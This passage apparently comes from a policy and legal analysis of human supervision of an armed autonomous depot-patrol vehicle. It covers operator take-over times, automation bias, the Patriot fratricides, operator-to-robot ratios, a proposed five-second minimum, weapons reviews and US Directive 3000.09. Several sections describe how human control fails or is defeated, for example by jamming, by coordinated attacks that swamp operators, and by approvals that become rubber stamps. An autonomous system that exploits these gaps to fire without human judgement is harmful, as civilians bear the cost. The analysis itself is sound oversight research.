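The exercises do not establish that intervention generally makes results worse. DARPA's announcement describes what the swarms could do but does not compare missions with and without human intervention. The threats at Fort Campbell were also printed markers. A robot could read from a distance that a marker stood for a person, but had to get closer to read whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless. An operator has little to add when reading such a marker, but could help much more in judging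 whether a man is carrying a rake or a weapon.

An army could make the missing comparison on a training ground. Actors would stage contacts A and C many times, sometimes with the vehicle acting alone and sometimes with an operator who had been doing other work. Testers would count wrongful shots, missed attackers and lost vehicles in each condition. They should jam the link in some trials without telling the operator which ones.

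## Whether the operator can take over in time

A handover can work as designed and still finish too late. The alert sounds, the link holds and the operator gives the right command, but the drone has already hit the vehicle. Whether the operator can take over in time depends on how much time he has and how much he needs. A commander can estimate the time available from distances and speeds. For decades, psychologists have measured parts of the time a person needs, recently by asking car drivers to take back control from a computer.

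### The time budget

The operator is in time only if five steps together take less time than the contact allows:

recognition + alert + re-orientation + decision + command < time available

The vehicle first has to notice something that warrants calling the operator (recognition), and the alert has to reach him. He then has to work out what is happening in front of the vehicle (re-orientation) and make a decision, and his command has to take effect. If, for illustration, recognition takes 1 second, the alert 1, re-orientation 7, the decision 3 and the command 0.5, the total is 12.5 seconds.

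At 1.4 m/s, the man in contact A needs about 71 seconds to walk 100 m, so the operator has almost a minute to spare. The drone in contact B arrives after 12 seconds, half a second before the operator's command takes effect. These values are invented, so half a second means little, but 1 second is an optimistic allowance for recognition. If the vehicle takes 4 seconds to recognise the drone, as in the earlier example, the command takes effect after 15.5 seconds. The operator has no time to take over in contact C, because the first sign of it is a bullet.

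The figures for contacts A and C depend on assumptions. The 71 seconds in contact A apply only if the man has to reach the vehicle to do any harm. If the long object is a rifle and he raises it at 100 m, the operator has only a second or two, which is too short to take over. In contact C, the operator cannot prevent the first shot, but neither he nor the vehicle has to return fire immediately. Once the vehicle has driven behind a wall, the operator may have several minutes to study the farmhouse.

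The same calculation gives the distance at which the vehicle has to recognise a threat. In 12.5 seconds a walking man covers 17.5 m, a drone at 25 m/s covers 313 m, and one at 50 m/s covers 625 m. Better sensors can therefore give the operator more time, but each extra second requires recognising these drones 25 to 50 m farther away.

An operator who takes over late may still reduce the harm. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long a person takes to correct the failure. If the vehicle wrongly opens fire in contact A with a gun that shoots ten rounds a second, stopping it one second sooner prevents up to ten shots.

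### How long drivers need

The 7-second figure comes from research on cars. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarise earlier work as showing that drivers who have been looking elsewhere need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. Drivers regain it in stages, so the single figure is a simplification.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos of a motorway from the driver's viewpoint. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. They then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own, faster, or the same. Their counts of the cars improved as the videos lengthened to about 7 seconds, and their placement improved up to about 12. Their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Eye tracking was consistent with people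 first locating everything and only then following how each thing moves. An operator who joins contact A would probably see the man quickly but take longer to tell whether he is approaching or just passing.

Anticipating hazards also takes time. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, such as a spot where a hidden pedestrian might step out. They needed at least 8 seconds to match the hazard detection of drivers who had been in control throughout.

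People act well before they reach this level of understanding. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from an alert or a critical event to their first braking, steering or button press. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers faced such different demands. Those who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

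In the table, these measurements replace the 7 seconds in the time budget. In the last row, the 2.7 seconds also replace the time for the decision and the command, because a take-over time already includes both.

| What the operator achieves | Time | Total | Contact A (71 s) | Contact B (12 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how many things are around him | 7 s | 12.5 s | 58.5 s to spare | 0.5 s late |
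| Anticipates a hidden hazard | 8 s | 13.5 s | 57.5 s to spare | 1.5 s late |
| Knows where things are | 12 s | 17.5 s | 53.5 s to spare | 5.5 s late |
| Judges how they are moving | 20 s or more | at least 25.5 s | at most 45.5 s to spare | at least 13.5 s late |
| Makes a first response | 2.7 s | 4.7 s | 66.3 s to spare | 7.3 s to spare |

Contact A leaves the operator enough time in every row of the table. Contact B leaves him time to react but not to understand the scene. If he approves a shot after 2.7 seconds, he has probably checked too little for his approval to add much, and the drone has flown another 68 m while the vehicle waited for it.

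If the operator cannot take over in time, people have to control the shot by other means. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes limits on how people use a weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision by a person who can intervene. Supervision comes too late for contact B, so the commander has to rely on the other two, for example by allowing fire only at drones and only over ground he has kept clear of people.

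### From the driver's seat to the operator's desk

Several of Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that the depot operator would be slower than their average driver. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers took about a second longer the first time they had to take over than the second time, and the operator may go weeks between real contacts. In a few studies, people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer. People took about 1.4 seconds longer to take over after an alert they could only see than after one they could hear or feel, so the army should at least give the operator a loud alarm.

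Average take-over times are also a poor guide to the worst cases. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) point out that take-over times are usually skewed, with a minority of people taking far longer than the mean. A system that allows only the average time will fail these people. Zhang and colleagues add that reported averages leave out anyone who never responded. At the depot, the commander should worry most about an operator who never responds.

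Nearly all these experiments took place in simulators. Liang and colleagues compare them with 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. The people in the cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they were more like a sentry who has been watching the screen all along than someone on the phone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that operators are twice as fast outside the simulator.

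The driving results probably serve best as a lower limit on the time an operator needs to understand a scene. A driver is in the scene, can turn his head and usually knows he has to avoid the obstacle. The operator looks through a camera at a place he may never have visited, and has to judge whether a stranger means to kill somebody. Lu and colleagues warn that their results may be too low, since their participants were watching simple traffic, had nothing else to do and knew that questions were coming. They also conclude that no single warning time can suit every situation.

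The operator has some advantages: nobody is shooting at him, he can train on the same few kinds of contact, and a veto needs only one button. These would mainly shorten the time he needs to decide and give the command. He loses some of them if he also has to drive the vehicle. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research suggesting that a driver may need 20 or even 40 seconds to fully stabilise his control of the car.

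### Someone who watches all night

An army could avoid the 7 seconds by having somebody watch the screen throughout, but people who watch a machine work understand less than people who do the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave volunteers a navigation task with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the decision-making, and then made the system fail. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had mostly noticed the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching.

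Attention also fades over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and looked for an occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Conditions on a depot patrol are close to those in the experiment, because each circuit takes 100 minutes and nothing happens on most of them. Shorter shifts would help but would require more people.

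Automation bias affects alert operators too. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it did not flag, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. Many also followed the aid's advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites research which found that operators under time pressure are less likely to check a recommendation before accepting it.

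A half-day course on AI could do more harm than good if it leads operators to trust the system too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

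The operator at the depot could also make the opposite error and dismiss real alarms. With the classifier from the earlier example, only about 5 of 25 alarms concern an attacker, so after enough false alarms he may start dismissing them all. He will then be right about four times out of five, and his record will look good until an attack, but he will let nearly every attacker through.

None of these experiments tested soldiers returning to an armed robot from other work, and there are few published tests of this kind. The eight soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' virtual town described how much control they felt they had. Their answers are useful to designers but do not show how many seconds they would need to take over.

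### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base and killed both men aboard. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, and the people on duty who had the authority to prevent the launch did not do so.

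ARI bases its account on the work of John Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the US Army Research Laboratory. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concludes that with so little time, it hardly matters whether a system is in automatic or manual mode.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The crew was already at its consoles, so it did not need the 7 seconds for re-orientation. Without them, the illustrative budget falls to 5.5 seconds, which would have fitted within the time available. But a person with just enough time to respond does not have time to question the computer's classification, and the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile coming towards the crew.

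The second shooting is more disturbing for designers because the Army had already tried to fix the problem. It had told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. The tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

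The depot vehicle could fail in the same way. If its operator switches it to hold fire and later presses "resume patrol", he may unintentionally restore its permission to shoot. Designers can prevent this by requiring a separate command to restore fire permission.

Two shootings cannot show how often supervisors fail, because a crew that correctly stops a launch rarely makes the news. Patriot crews also saw symbols on a radar display, whereas the depot operator would see the man himself. But the researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, whom ARI cites, think the problem is general. In their view, decades of using air-defence systems have accustomed armed forces to operators who approve what the machine proposes.

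### One operator for ten robots

So far the operator has had only one vehicle to supervise. Armies want him to supervise several, because needing fewer people is one of the main attractions of autonomy. Suppose that one operator supervises ten vehicles, that each has a contact every two hours on average, and that each contact occupies him for 6 minutes. He then has 5 contacts an hour, which take up 30 minutes, so his load (the fraction of his time that is occupied) is 0.5.

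The operator is free half the time, so if contacts happen at random and calls wait in a queue, half of all calls come while he is dealing with another robot. If every contact takes exactly 6 minutes, those calls wait 6 minutes on average. He has to start on contact A within about 58 seconds, and about 46% of calls would wait longer than that.

Adding operators greatly reduces the chance that a robot has to wait, as long as any operator can answer any robot. About 10% of calls come when all operators are busy if there are two operators, and about 1.5% if there are three. Adding robots increases the chance of a wait. With 20 robots and one operator, work arrives as fast as the operator can do it, and the queue grows without limit.

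Whether the operator is free to respond also depends on the rule for when vehicles call him. Under the cruder rule of calling about anyone who comes near, each vehicle makes about 36 calls a night, so ten vehicles would make about 36 calls an hour over a ten-hour night. Even if the operator dealt with each call in a minute, he would be busy about 60% of the time.

All these figures are based on the assumption that contacts are unrelated, but an enemy can coordinate them. If he attacks five robots at the same moment, the operator reaches the last one 24 minutes later, although the operator's average load for the month hardly changes. The enemy can also send an unarmed person towards each of four robots to keep the operator busy, and approach the fifth with a weapon. Villagers may occupy the operator in the same way by accident, for example when they all walk home from a wedding past the patrol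 routes.

The software could put urgent calls first. This would help when a drone and a pedestrian arrive together, but it would rank people by the same classification the operator is supposed to check. An attacker misclassified as a farmer would go to the back of the queue. Commanders should therefore have enough operators for the worst few minutes they expect, although this removes much of the saving in personnel.

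### The proposal for a five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule in operations if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about 7. It presents 5 seconds as a low minimum that makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it.

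The evidence for 5 seconds is thin. ARI relies largely on Lu and colleagues' motorway videos, none of which lasted exactly 5 seconds. Participants kept improving at placing the cars beyond 7 seconds, and at judging speed for much longer. ARI's comment on the Patriot also counts against its proposal. If automatic and manual modes are much the same when an operator has 10 seconds or less, a weapon that allows him 5 seconds gives him little control.

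A more serious gap is that the minimum delay does not settle what happens when the 5 seconds run out. If the weapon may then fire unless somebody has objected, the depot operator can hardly use his veto. In the illustrative budget he needs 10.5 seconds after the alert reaches him, so the vehicle would fire at the man in contact A about halfway through that time. If the weapon must instead wait for approval, that requirement protects the operator's control over the decision, and the 5 seconds only stop him from approving too fast. ARI says it wants human approval to be the normal arrangement, but the statute would have to require that separately, because a minimum delay does not.

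The exceptions could also remove much of the rule's effect. Contact B would probably fall under the exclusion for urgent defence, which is reasonable for a gun that fires only at drones. But a manufacturer could describe the whole patrol vehicle as a defensive system, which would extend the exclusion to contact A. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to weapons that fire at objects with nobody in them. The waiver is harder to fix, because commanders will most want it when the enemy is jamming their links, and a longer window doesn't help an operator who cannot be reached.

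The proposal does have an advantage over vaguer standards, because an inspector can read from a log whether 5 seconds passed, while it is much harder to establish whether somebody exercised judgement. A fixed rule with a formal waiver would also put the burden of justification on those who would remove the human decision, as ARI wants.

Liang and colleagues suggest a better way to choose the number, in which the car predicts how long its driver needs in the present situation and adds a margin. They warn that if the time is too long, people may treat a very early call as a false alarm. For an armed patrol, testers could measure how long operators take to reach a correct decision when an alert interrupts the other work they usually do, and set the minimum at a time that 95% of them can meet. If that came to 20 seconds, the vehicle would have to hold its fire against people for at least that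 long while it waited for an answer. A commander who could not accept that delay would need someone already watching.

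## Whether the patrol may lawfully be sent

If no operator can take over in time, people have to make every decision about force before the vehicle leaves the depot. The law of war provides two chances to check those decisions. A state's lawyers review a new weapon before the army adopts it, and a commander later decides whether to send it on a particular patrol.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The depot vehicle is a means of warfare. Sending it past a village at night with nobody supervising is plausibly a method, since lawyers use that word for tactics and procedures. States that have joined the protocol must review both. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, customary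 law obliges other states, including the United States, to review the weapon before using it, but lawyers disagree about whether it also obliges them to review the method.

Reviewers consider how the army intends to use the weapon, not every way someone might misuse it. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can aim it at a specific military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Schmitt and Thurnher say proportionality and precautions fall outside the review in nearly all cases, because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. A commander whose vehicle has passed its review still has to work out whether it may lawfully fire on the farmhouse.

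Whether a weapon passes legal review can depend on its intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may still pass if its owners mean to use it only where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert. The owners must be able to confine it to such places, and arguably to limited periods, since few places stay free of civilians for long. A weapon meant for use against people in towns is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The depot route runs past a village, so the vehicle must be able to make that distinction. A manufacturer could avoid this requirement by describing the vehicle as a robot for closed military zones, but the commander could not then rely on the review when sending it past the village.

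Reviewers can test kinds of encounter, though not an engagement that nobody has foreseen, and they should be clear about how little a clean record proves. Suppose testers stage 300 encounters with harmless people and the vehicle fires at none of them. If it wrongly fired at 1% of harmless people, this result would occur only about 5% of the time, so the testers can reasonably rule out a rate much above 1%. But at a 1% rate, a vehicle that met 1,000 harmless people in four weeks would fire at about ten of them. The testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence.

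Even from 3,000 staged encounters, the reviewer can learn only about situations that resemble them. He should have people from outside the design team invent some of the encounters, including attempts to fool the vehicle. He should also record the distances, light and weather of the tests and make those conditions part of the approval. If nobody tested the vehicle in fog, for example, the review does not cover how it behaves in fog.

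How thorough these reviews are depends on the state. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that each state conducts its own reviews, with no international oversight or agreed standards. States that import weapons may also lack the engineers to question what the manufacturer tells them.

### Software that changes after approval

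Schmitt and Thurnher read the law as requiring a new review after any significant modification, and US Air Force policy also requires one for contemplated modifications. It is hard to decide which software changes are significant. An engineer who lowers the confidence at which a long object counts as a rifle changes one number, and the vehicle may then shoot people it would not have shot the day before. Retraining the classifier on new images can change its outputs in unintended ways. Engineers can also change software within hours, as they did in DARPA's swarm exercise.

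A reviewer could handle this by approving a range of settings after tests at both ends, and listing the changes that cancel the approval. The list should include a retrained classifier, a new type of target, a different fallback and a different gun. A corrected route map could be used without new approval, unless it also moved the areas where the vehicle may fire. Testers could replay recordings of the original encounters for each retrained version with little effort, but they would still have to stage some new ones.

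Software that keeps learning during the patrol is a harder case, because it changes without anyone deciding to modify it. Boulanin and colleagues note in their 2020 study, published jointly by SIPRI and the ICRC, that people have called such weapons "unpredictable by design". The reviewer should insist that the targeting software stop learning before the vehicle leaves. The army can still collect data on patrol, retrain the software at the depot and submit the new version for review.

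### When the attack begins

Distinction, proportionality and precautions are mainly rules about attacks, and a defensive shot is an attack too. But the protocol's definition of an attack does not specify when one begins. In their 2021 study, Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide this. The first is to ask when somebody comes into direct danger. That could be when the vehicle selects the man in contact A as a target, when it first identifies him as a possible one, or when somebody switches on the targeting software, which from then on compares everyone it detects with its target profiles (the descriptions of what it may attack). The second is to look for the human act that starts the attack. A 1996 treaty on landmines treats placing a mine as using it, and the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activating it.

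In a 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have detected him. The United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

Both answers create a problem for a patrol. If the attack begins when the vehicle leaves the depot with its gun live, a person has decided to attack, but before there is a target. Attackers must direct each attack at a specific military objective, and whatever the patrol happens to meet does not count as one. If the attack begins only when the vehicle selects the rifleman in contact C, there is a specific target but nobody to verify it. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the commander may be asleep when the vehicle makes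 its selection.

A legal reviewer should probably treat the attack as starting at activation, because then a person has to apply the rules to every part of the circuit. People who prefer the later starting point can cite ordinary patrols, since nobody thinks a squad of soldiers begins an attack by walking out of the gate. But soldiers can still make judgements when they meet someone, while the vehicle, like a moving minefield, has only the judgements that people made beforehand.

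The activation reading also gives the commander a reason to keep the gun locked. Boulanin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a weapon may be an exception to this reading if people activate it outside its operational area and it begins searching only on arrival. By the same reasoning, a vehicle that leaves with its gun locked has not begun an attack. If only a person can unlock the gun, the decision to attack comes minutes or seconds before the shot, when that person can see the potential target.

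### Judging a target nobody has seen

Before departure, the commander can check whether everything that fits a target description on the route that night will be a lawful target. He cannot verify the man in contact A individually, because he does not know that the vehicle will meet him. Checking a description works well for things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, and fairly well for attack drones. It works badly for people, because a fighter who surrenders or collapses from a wound is no longer a lawful target but still largely fits the description.

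A target description based only on place, such as anyone on the depot route after curfew, would cover a man running to fetch a midwife. Some states presume that everyone inside a defined area of heavy fighting is a lawful target, and some accept height, age or gait as evidence that a person is a fighter. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that such indicators alone are arguably not enough to identify a lawful target.

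Schmitt and Thurnher propose that, for proportionality, a person set a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance. In their example, the weapon may attack a tank if its estimate of civilian deaths is within the limit, and they think a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander should not send a weapon with that limit built in. Because a target's value changes with the situation, they want the limits to be either very conservative or adjustable.

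Armies already have a formal method for estimating civilian harm from a weapon's accuracy and blast, the construction of nearby buildings, and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher are confident that software could make similar estimates. But they explain that armies use the result to decide how senior the officer approving the attack must be. That officer still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

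They would treat doubt about a person's status similarly. The software could count a small body as evidence of a child and a fired weapon as evidence of a fighter, and it would hold fire when doubt exceeded a preset level. They accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. By that standard, the depot patrol needs a low limit on doubt, because nothing happens on most nights.

All these settings depend on what the commander knew when he chose them. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a person last programmed the weapon. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any hour of an event that would change the commander's mind, such as a family returning to the farmhouse. The chance is about 8% over one 100-minute circuit and 40% over a ten-hour night. If an officer checks the latest information before each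 circuit, his judgement is never more than 100 minutes old, and this takes only six checks a night.

Another part of Article 57 may restrict the commander more than any of this. It requires him to choose, as far as feasible, the means of attack that will do least harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, conclude that a commander may not use one if a human-controlled system would do less harm to civilians, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. Supervising the vehicle from a desk in the depot puts an operator in no additional danger. The commander therefore needs a good reason to send the vehicle past the village unsupervised if an operator is free, the link works and supervision would make a wrongful shot less likely.

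### Whether the law requires a person to make each judgement

Schmitt and Thurnher think the law requires reasonable care and lawful results, but not a human at the moment of firing. Jensen and Sharp, who argue for reentry, also think taking people out of the loop is probably lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher do not claim that a machine can weigh a family's lives against a military advantage. They expect people to keep making such judgements for the foreseeable future, but earlier, when they program the weapon and above all when a commander orders it into battle. The machine then only checks whether it has reached a limit that somebody set. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law holds soldiers to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection, and that nobody should demand more of a machine.

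Many experts and some states, by contrast, hold that people must make these judgements however good the software becomes. Boulanin and colleagues give the main reasons in their 2020 study. Judging proportionality means comparing civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the comparison depends on circumstances that may have changed since someone wrote the program. The ICRC seriously doubts that armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully in most circumstances, particularly over large areas, for long periods or in surroundings that change unpredictably. A nightly patrol past a village would at least involve unpredictable surroundings.

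Human Rights Watch also argues from the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. The group argues that a machine without compassion cannot satisfy the principles of humanity, and that public unease about such machines shows that they conflict with the dictates of public conscience. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties now cover weapons thoroughly. Public conscience is also weak evidence of law here, because opinion polls on autonomous weapons have produced differing results.

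Contact C shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the commander lets the vehicle return fire at a building if the expected number of civilian deaths is below 0.1. A family of four owns the farmhouse, and each person inside would have a 10% chance of dying in a burst of fire. The commander has heard that the family mostly stays with relatives, so he puts the chance that they are at home at 20%. The expected harm is 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.08 deaths, and the vehicle may fire. But the family came home that afternoon, so the true figure is 0.4, four times the limit. The vehicle cannot detect this because its thermal camera shows only the outside of the walls.

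On Schmitt and Thurnher's view, the commander acted lawfully if his estimate and the limit of 0.1 were both reasonable, but not if one phone call to the village would have told him that the family was back. Their opponents would object to any single limit set at dusk, because stopping the rifleman is worth little while he is hitting armour plate and a great deal once he is shooting at soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher could answer that the software might use two limits. But they also reject the view that protecting one's own forces counts as military advantage when weighing proportionality. Saving the vehicle therefore adds nothing to the case for firing, which rests only on the value of stopping one rifleman. Even under the more permissive reading, it is hard to see how a commander could justify letting the vehicle shoot at an inhabited house.

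Putting a person into the decision does not by itself solve contact C, since an operator who joins after the third shot does not know who is in the farmhouse either. But he can telephone somebody who does, or decide that he knows too little to shoot. He can also spare a man whom the law would let him kill. Boulanin and colleagues value this discretion, and they also want someone who can explain his reasons afterwards and let others contest them. Their case for both is ethical, and it is less certain that existing law requires either.

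The wording of the law favours a position between the two sides. Article 57 puts duties on people, so it is hard to treat the vehicle as the decision-maker. But the article does not say how soon before the shot a person must decide, and armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall. It is reasonable to conclude that a person must make a real judgement about each attack, which may cover several shots if he can foresee what they will hit. He can foresee this for drones over empty fields, but not for the farmhouse.

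### Mission limits and what they cost

Mission limits reduce what the commander has to foresee. He will still not know when the vehicle will fire or at which object, but he can know what kind of object it will fire at, where the bullets will go and how old his information is. The table shows one possible limit of each kind for the depot patrol.

| Limit | What the commander can then foresee | What the patrol loses |
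|---|---|---|
| Area: no firing where bullets could reach the village | Shots will not hit villagers in their homes | Attackers can approach from the village side |
| Duration: a new authorisation for each circuit | His information is at most 100 minutes old | An officer has to stay awake all night |
| Target type: drones only | The vehicle will not choose a person as a target | It cannot stop an attacker on foot |
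| Force: short bursts, no explosives | A mistake will probably harm few people | A rifleman behind a thick wall is safe |

The commander has to draw the area limit around the places where bullets may land, because machine-gun bullets can travel for kilometres and a vehicle can hit houses even when it stays well away from them. The limit therefore restricts the directions of fire as well as the route. The commander also needs to update the map when, for example, people start sleeping in a barn at harvest time.

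If he sets all four limits, the vehicle may shoot only at drones, in directions he has checked, for one circuit at a time. Any shot it fires under those limits is unforeseen only in a narrow sense, as is a shot by a ship's missile defences. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. An attack drone built for war meets that test, but a civilian drone carrying a grenade may not.

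The commander can also control the surroundings by fencing off a strip around the depot, putting up warning signs and letting the vehicle operate only inside the fence. This protects villagers better than any classifier does, but they may lose a path or part of a field. It still does not justify letting the vehicle shoot intruders unsupervised, because an intruder may surrender, be wounded or be a child who ignored the sign. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a person will probably have to supervise or approve the shooting in all circumstances when a weapon is used against people. They think limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough without supervision only for some weapons used against objects.

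Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which running robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. By this formula, the depot vehicle needs three people if the gun is its only payload. A small garrison might do better to send those three on patrol instead, unless the main purpose is to keep them out of danger.

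The legal limits on an autonomous patrol apply to shooting. The vehicle can still watch 12 km of road, warn the depot, light up an intruder and follow him with its cameras. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Schmitt and Thurnher quote, argues that the law confines autonomous weapons so tightly that it makes them useless, which overstates the problem for a patrol. Wagner is nearer the truth if the depot has no soldiers who can respond to the warning. The commander may then want to remove the limits, but a shortage of soldiers does not make that lawful.

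### What changes when an operator answers

Article 57 also requires an army to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. Some states and experts infer that an army must always supervise an autonomous weapon, since otherwise nobody could stop the attack. Boulanin and colleagues cite an argument by Thurnher, Schmitt's co-author, that the rule of precautions may require more human control than the rules of distinction and proportionality do.

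Other states reply that this reading could outlaw every missile that nobody can recall, and that the law requires only what is feasible. They add that in some conditions an automated air-defence system may take precautions better than a person can. They are probably right that there is no general duty to supervise. But once a handover has succeeded, an operator who has a picture of the scene, a working stop button and enough time can feasibly stop the attack. By these states' own argument, he then probably has a duty to stop it, which he did not have while he was on the phone.

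The handover also affects what is "apparent". If the vehicle's camera recorded a woman carrying a child into the farmhouse and nobody saw the recording, it is doubtful that the child's presence was apparent to anyone. If the alert includes that clip, the operator knows about the child and has to act on that knowledge. This gives an army a perverse incentive to show its operators less, or to leave out the stop button. The duty to take feasible precautions should prevent that, because an army that could have fitted a stop button cheaply will struggle to justify leaving it out. An army has a better excuse if a constant radio signal would have revealed the vehicle's position to the enemy.

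The operator's duties depend on the kind of control he takes. If he has a veto, his main duty is to stop an attack he can see is unlawful. If the vehicle needs his approval, he is arguably one of those who "decide upon" the attack, so he must also verify the target and weigh the expected harm before approving it. Boulanin and colleagues warned in 2020 that approval can become a rubber stamp, in which case the weapon is autonomous in practice. A reviewer should therefore not count an approval step as human control unless tests show that operators reject bad targets.

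Stopping and restarting raise a smaller problem. In their 2021 study, Boulanin and colleagues say that a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, that resuming a suspended one may not, and that the two may be hard to tell apart. An operator who pauses the vehicle in contact A and restarts it ten minutes later may think that the commander's original judgement still covers him. But by then the man may have left, and his brother may have come out to look for him. The depot's orders should treat every restart of the gun as a new decision.

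The operator can carry out his duty only if he has time, as he does in contact A. He also has time in contact C once the vehicle is behind a wall, so if he lets it shoot at the farmhouse, he shares in the decision to shoot. In contact B he is too late to stop anything, so the decision to send the vehicle has to justify the shot by itself, as if there were no operator.

The commander has to expect the same result when the enemy jams the link. Boulanin and colleagues say the army needs tighter limits on the weapon itself if an enemy may be able to cut off supervision. Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagree with them about much else, say a commander who expects jamming should recognise that the launch is probably his last chance to exercise judgement. The commander should therefore assess the patrol as though the link will fail at the worst moment. If the vehicle holds its fire against people whenever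 it loses contact, he can send it past the village without depending on the radio. If it keeps shooting within its mission limits, he must be able to justify in advance any shot those limits allow, including one at the farmhouse.

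## What national policies and the treaty talks require

A government can forbid its commanders to do things that the law of war allows, so the commander also has to check his country's policy on autonomous weapons before sending the depot vehicle out. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons yet, although states have been discussing one for more than ten years. The US policy is probably the most detailed any state has published, and the Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting it.

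### The American directive

If the depot belongs to the US Army, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

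Under the second definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class or type of target is not. The commander therefore can't make the vehicle count as semi-autonomous by selecting "attack drones" before it leaves.

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary does not define. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

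On this reading, a commander who studies the route at dusk and then sends out the vehicle may have exercised enough judgement for the whole night. The "appropriate" level of judgement is presumably higher near a village than in an empty desert, but the directive leaves that decision to the people who approve the weapon.

### Which patrols need senior approval

In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces start using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves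 in unintended ways.

Whether the depot vehicle needs this review depends on what it may shoot at and who is supervising.

| What the vehicle may do | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
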